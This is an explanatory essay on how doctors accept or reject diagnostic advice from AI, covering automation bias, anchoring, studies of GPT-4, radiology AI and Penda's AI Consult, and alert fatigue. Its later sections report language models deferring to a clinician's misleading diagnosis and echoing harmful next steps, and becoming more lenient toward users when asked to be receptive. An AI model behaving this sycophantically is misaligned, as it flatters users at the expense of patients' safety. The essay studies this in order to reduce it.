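People tend to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, even when the adviser is just as good, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know all the reasons for their own view but few of the adviser's. The woman's doctor remembers her history, the triage note and the BNP result, but has only a paragraph from the model.

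Disagreement can also lower the doctor's opinion of the adviser, and this is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of heart failure, and a clot is the only alternative. The doctor consults a diagnostic model for the first time and thinks it equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. If the model answers "clot", the doctor should raise the chance of a clot from 5% to only 11%, and the chance that the model is useless from 50% to 78%.

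A doctor who was only 75% sure would, given the same answer, raise their estimate of the chance of a clot from 25% to 44%. So the reaction of the doctor who was 95% sure is sensible if that confidence was justified. But doctors are often surer than they should be, and an overconfident doctor who reasons perfectly from that starting point will still dismiss good objections as the model's mistakes.

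### Good advice that doctors don't use

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their ordinary resources, such as Google. The researchers scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which was 16 points higher than the doctors without it in the statistical analysis.

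The doctors didn't record a diagnosis before consulting GPT-4, so the trial can't give either rate or show whether they saw better answers and rejected them. *Augmentation or erosion* lists ineffective prompting, anchoring on first ideas and dismissal of correct suggestions as possible explanations, but notes that nobody tested them. Prompting could explain much of the result. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. A doctor who asks a narrow question about BNP may never get an answer that mentions clots.

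Some studies did find a benefit. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes a trial of 92 doctors in which GPT-4 raised scores on patient-care decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. The doctors in Everett's study, who used a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration, also improved.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing how doctors weigh advice. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with estimates from an AI system called CheXpert. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own towards them, but they did not become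 more accurate on average.

To explain this, the researchers compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. The following formula summarises how the radiologists updated, where the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the AI's evidence:

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (likelihood ratio)^0.26

Under ideal updating, both exponents would be 1, provided the likelihood ratio counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The woman's doctor starts with odds of 1 to 9 for a clot. If the model supplies new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, ideal updating raises the chance of a clot to 40%, while a doctor who updated like these radiologists would arrive at 19%.

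But underweighting alone can't explain the results, because radiologists who adjusted their estimates too little in the right direction should still have become more accurate. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own, whereas the best use of both readings would on average have been to lower them. For example, if most X-rays are normal, a 30% chance of an abnormality looks like a warning to a radiologist who sees nothing wrong. The radiologists became less accurate when the AI's estimate was in the 20–60% range, and more accurate when it gave a very low chance of an abnormality.

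So the same radiologists relied too little on the AI overall and were still misled by it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, until radiologists learn to combine the AI's reading with their own properly, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

### Bad advice that doctors follow

Automation bias is relying too much on an automated system's output. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

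In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell to 61.7%, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues expected time pressure in real hospitals to make such errors worse.

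Training in AI use doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in it had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

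Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors used it. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases must have been around 62%, because the average of 62% and 90.5% is about 76%. That is a big drop, but the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A wrong recommendation made no difference if the doctor would have missed the diagnosis anyway. Jabbour's study is better evidence of harm because it measured how the clinicians did without AI.

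The largest drops in accuracy come from mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The paper also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves but told doctors that some of it came from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of where doctors were told it came from. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary effect of seeing a suggested diagnosis, like the family doctor's guess in the Basel experiment.

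A doctor whose diagnosis matches an AI's wrong suggestion may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI listened to doctors talking to simulated patients and suggested diagnoses during the consultations. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when the doctor could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 cases (40%) when it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the doctors would probably have made most of those 29 mistakes without seeing the suggestion.

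Evidence from real patients is mixed. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart tracing reports that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners. But *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists, found no sign that the specialists copied it. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by specialists who had received the chatbot's report from notes by those who hadn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test wouldn't detect an occasional wrong diagnosis taken from the chatbot.

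### Studies that report both rates

Experiments that plant errors in an aid's advice make the aid wrong much more often than it normally would be. In trials of useful software, an overall gain can hide the errors the software causes. A few recent studies compare each doctor's diagnosis before and after advice from a working system, so they show both the diagnoses that improve and those that get worse.

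In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and residents saw 100 images of eardrums, then saw them again three months later with an AI's diagnosis. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026), radiologists used DeepSeek-R1 to interpret findings from brain scans. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025) had residents look for broken bones on children's X-rays. The table gives rates calculated from the published figures, with the 1990s software for comparison.

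| Task | Right before advice | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult written cases, 1990s software | 39% | 20% | 15% |
| Children's fractures | 88% | 33% | 2% |
| Ear disease | 64% | 82% | 6% |
| Brain scans | 77% | 91% | 6% |

All three modern systems did more good than harm. In another 2026 study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases twice on the same day, first alone and then with a language model's help. With that help, they corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and never changed a right one to a wrong one.

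Doctors in these studies do change their minds when a decision aid disagrees with them. In the ear study, the clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times, and they switched to the AI's answer in 79% of those cases. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed were much more reluctant to adopt advice they disagreed with.

The ear study probably overstates how persuasive the AI was. Three months passed between viewings, and the clinicians took a median of three seconds per image, so some of them would have changed their answers without any advice. The researchers also excluded images on which two experts disagreed, which helps explain why the AI was right on 95 of the 100. None of these systems received the doctor's diagnosis before giving its own, unlike a chatbot that receives "probably heart failure" along with the findings.

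### What makes doctors accept or reject advice

#### Confidence

The AI helped Agarwal's radiologists when they were unsure and harmed them when they were confident that an abnormality was absent. That seems to favour consulting the AI only when in doubt, which works only for doctors who can tell when they are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI.

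#### Expertise

Experience only partly protects doctors from bad advice. Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were still 37 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In *AISIM* (2025), when all three of an AI's suggestions were wrong, users who could see them had 3.8 times the odds of matching them compared with users who couldn't. The study found no significant difference between general practitioners and specialist radiologists.

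Experience can also lead doctors to reject good advice. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements and senior residents in 84%. The professors started with 79% accuracy and the residents with 65%, but with the AI the professors reached 90% and the residents 94%, so the professors would have done better to trust it more. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of a condition of the gullet, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. Experts in that study were more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, even after the AI had supported the right one.

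Whether doctors should resist therefore depends on how good the aid is compared with them. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* which argues that where AI consistently beats doctors, AI alone also beats doctors using AI. Doctors who overrule a better aid will usually make things worse. But if they always defer to the aid, they are no longer checking it, so a hospital that wants doctors as a safeguard needs them to resist sometimes.

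#### Explanations

Explanations have so far done little to help doctors tell good AI advice from bad, although they ought to help by giving doctors something to check. About half of Jabbour's clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions, according to The Hospitalist. When the predictions were biased, these clinicians were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.7% for those who saw no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell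 right advice from wrong.

An AI's fluent explanations may affect people differently depending on what they know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues tested an AI that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions to nearly 800 people. For laypeople, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Family doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did. This fits Mamede's result that knowing which clinical findings distinguish one diagnosis from another protects doctors from a planted diagnosis.

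#### Timing

Even experienced doctors in Xu's study deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially if the suggestion came with an explanation. Forming a view first protects a doctor from the AI's mistakes, but it also gives the doctor a diagnosis to defend. The better order depends on whether the doctor's errors or the AI's are the bigger worry.

### Would a model that disagrees more help?

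Doctors don't appear to reject every objection, so how often a model raises one may matter. But the evidence suggests that more disagreement helps only if doctors can tell good objections from bad ones.

To see why, suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly. The independent reader from the earlier examples disputes 95% of the doctor's errors and 20% of the correct diagnoses. The deferring reader disputes 50% of the errors and 5% of the correct diagnoses. A third reader, the contrarian, disputes every error and 60% of the correct diagnoses. Suppose also that a justified objection always names the right diagnosis. In the fourth column, the doctor accepts a third of all objections. In the last column, the doctor accepts a third of the justified objections and a tenth of the mistaken ones.

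| Reader | Justified objections | Mistaken objections | Net gain in right diagnoses, undiscerning doctor | Net gain, discerning doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring | 12.5 | 3.75 | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| Independent | 23.75 | 15 | +2.9 | +6.4 |
| Contrarian | 25 | 45 | −6.7 | +3.8 |

Replacing the deferring reader with the independent one doesn't help the undiscerning doctor, because the extra mistaken objections cancel out the extra justified ones. It helps the discerning doctor considerably, even though that doctor rejects two thirds of the justified objections. Neither doctor does best with the contrarian, so training a model simply to argue more would be a poor remedy for sycophancy.

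The sums also apply only if the doctor has to decide immediately who is right. On a ward, the doctor can examine the woman's calves, and a mistaken objection then takes a minute to check instead of leading the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Most of these experiments used images or written cases, which gave doctors nothing more to examine, so the results may understate how useful an objection can be to a doctor who still doubts it.

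#### When the model agrees

When a decision aid agrees with a doctor, it gives them no reason to look again. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people diagnosing themselves with AI, suggests that an AI that confirms a user's first diagnosis may entrench that diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong. Studies of changed diagnoses mostly miss this harm because the doctor has the same wrong diagnosis before and after the advice.

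Trusting agreement can be reasonable. In the ear study, the clinicians' first diagnosis matched the AI's 801 times, and the published totals imply that at most 16 of these shared diagnoses were wrong. The AI had seen only the image, not the clinician's diagnosis, so its agreement was strong evidence that the diagnosis was right.

Agarwal's results suggest how a doctor might handle replies from a model that has already read the doctor's diagnosis. Suppose the doctor mistakes the deferring model for an independent one, gives full weight to their own opinion, and gives the model's evidence the same low weight that the radiologists gave their decision aid's. The doctor starts out 75% likely to be right.

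| The model's reply | Chance the diagnosis is wrong, as the doctor sees it | Actual chance it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 14% | 15% |
| Objects | 33% | 77% |

When the aid agrees with the doctor, the two mistakes almost cancel, and the doctor's confidence is about right. When the aid disagrees, the mistakes add up, and this doctor would still think heart failure twice as likely as not. The weights come from radiologists reading a classifier's percentages and may not apply to doctors using a chatbot.

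## What must a diagnostic aid do to counteract anchoring?

A diagnostic aid has to give the doctor something to act on, not just register disagreement. It has to offer a diagnosis the doctor hasn't considered to counteract premature closure, and identify the findings that the favoured diagnosis explains badly to counteract anchoring. In either case, it should propose a test whose result would differ between the rival diagnoses, and do so before the doctor has started treatment and told the patient the plan.

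Suppose the 74-year-old woman's doctor types "74, known heart failure, breathless, BNP high, chest X-ray clear, probably acute heart failure" and asks for a second opinion.

| | Agreeable reply | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Acute heart failure is most likely. Pneumonia is possible. | Acute heart failure is most likely, but a clot in the lung is possible too. |
| Findings | The high BNP supports your diagnosis. | Her BNP may be high even when she is well, and a clot can raise it. The clear X-ray fits heart failure poorly. |
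| Next step | Treat the fluid and repeat the X-ray in the morning. | Compare her calves and ask if she has been in bed. If either suggests a clot, consider a CT scan now. |

Both replies put heart failure first, so a test that scored only the top diagnosis would rate them equally. The agreeable reply contains no false statements. But the useful reply leads the doctor to spend a minute examining the patient, and on the made-up figures used earlier, finding one swollen calf would raise the chance of a clot from 10% to 25%.

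### Suggesting what the doctor hasn't considered

Isabel is a program that takes a patient's main symptoms and returns a list of diagnoses to consider. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), 76 participants, from medical students to consultants, made plans for written cases and then revised them after consulting Isabel. They added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%) and never removed one. They added an inappropriate test in only seven episodes. But they also dropped important tests from their plans in 44 episodes and important treatment steps in 24.

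Doctors have to open a diagnostic program such as Isabel before it can help. In a trial in children's clinics, junior doctors looked at Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time, according to Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*. Kostopoulou's team therefore tested a list of possible diagnoses that appeared without doctors asking for it.

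### Before or after the first diagnosis?

In their trial, 297 British family doctors each diagnosed nine simulated patients online. A common disease could explain some, but not all, of each patient's symptoms. One patient, for instance, had a lung clot that resembled a chest infection. The doctors read a short introduction and then asked for whatever history, examination findings and tests they wanted.

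One group of doctors saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list had 17 entries on average, always included the correct diagnosis, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other diagnoses their questions hadn't ruled out. The rest had no help.

Doctors diagnosed 69% of cases correctly with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with no list. Only the early list's improvement over no list was statistically significant, at about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. This doesn't show that early advice is better than late advice, because the two groups differed by only four points and their plausible ranges overlap.

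In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) tested early lists of possible diagnoses in simulated consultations with actors as patients. The 34 doctors were right 49.5% of the time with their usual software and 58.3% when a list appeared as soon as they entered the reason for the visit. The session with the list always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain, although accuracy did not rise significantly within either session.

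The list also led doctors to take more notes, and to take them earlier. With their usual software, most doctors wrote nothing until the consultation was over, when they may remember mainly what fits their diagnosis. They recorded findings during the consultation when they used the new software, 12 per patient on average compared with fewer than two. This could matter a great deal to a second reader who sees only the notes. For example, a doctor who records each calf separately before settling on heart failure is less likely to write just "legs swollen".

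*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) reported a different result with 190 Canadian students, residents and practising doctors. Each worked through 16 written cases, half of them very hard. Participants used Isabel when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, or after reading the whole case. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was anywhere on their list.

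| Stage | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 12% | 11% |
| After early use of Isabel | 19% | – |
| After reading the whole case | 25% | 21% |
| After late use of Isabel | – | 30% |

The late group finished ahead, 30% to 25%. But no group reviewed the full case a second time without Isabel, so some or all of the late group's last nine-point gain may have come from the second look alone.

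The two designs differ in ways that probably explain the conflict. Sibbald's participants received every finding regardless of what they suspected, so an early suggestion couldn't lead them to ask a better question, while Kostopoulou's doctors had to ask for information. Sibbald and colleagues also point out that their late group was revising a list, whereas Kostopoulou's had already committed to a diagnosis. An aid could reasonably offer a list when the patient arrives and check the doctor's reasoning before treatment. The late check seems most likely to work if the doctor still has more than one diagnosis in mind.

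### The same software with real patients

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) tested the diagnostic system Isabel on 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments. The departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel. When it was available, nurses urged doctors to consult it straight after examining the patient. Within two weeks, 18% of patients had died, needed unplanned care, moved unexpectedly to intensive care or had their diagnosis changed, both with Isabel and without it.

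Isabel is meant to help doctors consider more diagnoses, but when patients left the department, doctors had recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients with it and 78% without it. Some doctors may have considered the suggestions and ruled them out. Hautz and colleagues offer other reasons why gains on written cases might disappear in a hospital. Doctors working on a written case can only make mistakes of reasoning, while those in a hospital also fail to collect findings and are often interrupted. A senior doctor also discussed every patient in the trial, which left fewer mistakes for the software to correct.

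The trial is good evidence against giving every emergency doctor a general list of diagnoses. It is weaker evidence about anchoring on a label, because it excluded patients who, like the woman with heart failure, came with another doctor's diagnosis or with a worsening of a known condition.

There is even less evidence on whether suggesting tests helps. Hautz and colleagues cite a Belgian trial called ELMO, in which software recommended laboratory tests to family doctors for 10,663 patients and made no difference to diagnostic error. But recommending suitable tests for a wide range of conditions differs from choosing one test to separate two rival diagnoses. The evidence for pointing out what the favoured diagnosis leaves unexplained is indirect and comes mostly from Mamede's trials of distinguishing findings.

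### Interrupting only when something looks wrong

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background. It interrupts only when it finds a serious problem. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design changed. In an early version, clinicians had to press a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician leaves an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines.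 A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. If a red pop-up appears, the clinician must read it before going on.

The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment among clinicians who had the tool. The drop in diagnostic errors equals one fewer for every 18 visits. History-taking improved most, which is an encouraging sign that the tool may counter premature closure, since a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may never ask the decisive question. But a tool that prompts clinicians to write more will improve the notes even if they treat patients the same way. Penda and OpenAI also ran the study themselves.

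GPT-4o was the model most easily led by a misleading list in Lopez's tests, and AI Consult shows it the clinician's diagnosis. It may have done better in AI Consult because Penda asked it to look for faults in the clinician's work rather than to write its own list. The study didn't test that explanation.

In a 2026 randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again rated the recorded diagnoses as more appropriate with the tool. Treatment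 failure was so rare that even a real improvement in diagnosis would be hard to detect in patients' outcomes, so a modest benefit is possible, but the trial did not show one.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was unjustified 72% of the time. Better alerts alone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, because clinicians already disregard many good ones.

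Alerts sometimes work as intended. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her notice an infant's abnormal heart sound, which she would have missed "on any other day." A specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

### Keeping the doctor's list from shaping the model's

An aid can't suggest a clot if the doctor's list has led it to leave the clot out of its answer. Lopez and colleagues tested two wording changes that might prevent this, separately and together. One put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's suggestions, and the other told the model that its user was an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes.

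A misleading list had reduced how often GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash included the right diagnosis, by 10.4 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Either change reversed these drops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis 70.5% of the time alone, 67.3% with a misleading list, and 73.0% when the statement of doubt was added. All three models kept the benefit of an expert's list. But the new wording did little to move the right diagnosis to the top of the list, except in Sonnet.

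The wording also made the models less likely to repeat the clinician's harmful next steps, at least the milder ones. These figures are averages across the three models, which answered each case 20 times.

| Possible harm | In at least one reply, before | After | In more than half of replies, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
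| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

With one version of the wording, GPT-5 repeated more of the potentially fatal steps (51.9% compared with 40.7%), though the percentages imply only 27 such steps, so the difference is three steps. Still, nobody should rely on a sentence in the prompt to stop the most dangerous advice.

A doctor who is sure but wrong won't type "I am not confident". Software could add the sentence every time. It would be untrue for some doctors, but the results with expert lists suggest that adding it would do little harm. Lopez and colleagues didn't test whether telling a model that its user is unsure also makes the model harder to correct, which would matter if the doctor came back from the bedside with a new finding.

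Another method ran the model 20 times on the same prompt and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the replies. Across all 21 versions of the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. It kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps but threw out another 20.5%.

The comparison makes the filter look better than it is, because the figures without it include steps that appeared in only one reply out of 20. The filter can't remove a mistake that the model makes consistently, and even with it, GPT-4o passed along 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps. The filter can also delete the suggestion a doctor needs to counter anchoring, such as a check for a clot that appears in seven replies out of 20. It would make more sense to apply the filter to risky treatments and let unusual diagnoses and harmless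 checks through.

For models that give way easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list before entering the doctor's. This costs almost nothing.

### Disagreeing politely

The useful reply still has to persuade a doctor who thinks the patient has heart failure. In psychology, receptiveness means showing that you have understood and considered another person's view, whether or not you agree with it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied receptiveness in replies to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and asked whether they were in the wrong.

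In one study, a model rewrote replies to be more receptive while still telling the person that they were at fault. Two hundred participants rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the person would be more likely to listen. Replies written by models gained only 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly receptive.

Asking a model to be receptive made it more deferential. The researchers compared how much blame a model assigned when the user told the story and when a neutral third person did. A score of 0.5 means the narrator made no difference, and a higher score means the model went easier on the user. When told to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead wrote their answer first and then reworded it without changing the verdict, they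 scored 0.48 and 0.50 respectively, and their replies still became much more receptive.

A diagnostic aid could work in the same order, settling its list of possible diagnoses and its reasons before writing something like "Heart failure is a sensible first thought, given her history. The clear X-ray doesn't fit it well, though, so please compare her calves before treating her." The reply is courteous, but a clot stays on the list and the doctor learns the reason for the concern. Isley and colleagues studied people's preferences in moral advice, so it is unknown whether this wording would change a doctor's mind.

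### False alarms, needless tests and fatigue

Doctors may object that an aid like this will flag everything, so they will order scans to be safe, find nothing, and learn to click past the warnings. Penda saw the start of this in testing. Red alerts for incomplete histories appeared so often that the team had to relax the standard, and a programming flaw caused one pop-up to trigger the next. Even in the finished version, the share of visits that began with a red result fell only from 45% to 35% over the study. That is high for a tool meant to interrupt only when necessary, although the fall suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the problems that triggered alerts.

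The trials give less support to the fear that diagnostic aids lead to needless tests. In the mock surgery, doctors ordered 2.8 tests per patient with the early list and 2.5 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out an increase of one test per patient. In the Swiss emergency departments, 40% of patients had a CT scan with Isabel and 38% without. Consultations at Penda took a median of 11 minutes with or without the aid. But these aids offered lists or flagged gaps, and none produced a counterargument to every diagnosis.

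An aid that did this would be useless for a rare condition. In Ly's study of veterans' hospitals, about 1% of breathless patients with heart failure were found to have a clot within 30 days. At that rate, ten of every 1,000 such patients would have a clot. Suppose that eight of those ten, and 10% of the other patients, have a finding that fits heart failure badly.

| When the aid mentions a clot | Warnings | Clots flagged | Warnings per clot flagged |
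|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Only when a finding fits heart failure badly | 107 | 8 | 13 |

The selective aid misses two clots, which is a real drawback. But doctors who get 100 warnings for every clot will soon stop reading them, and then the constant aid no longer helps them find any. Doctors can tolerate 13 warnings per clot if the aid first prompts them to do a quick check, such as looking at the patient's legs, and suggests a scan only if that check points to a clot.

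A selective aid also has to be able to agree with a diagnosis. If the woman's X-ray had shown fluid, her calves had been the same size and she had been on her feet all week, the right reply to "probably acute heart failure" would have been a short yes.
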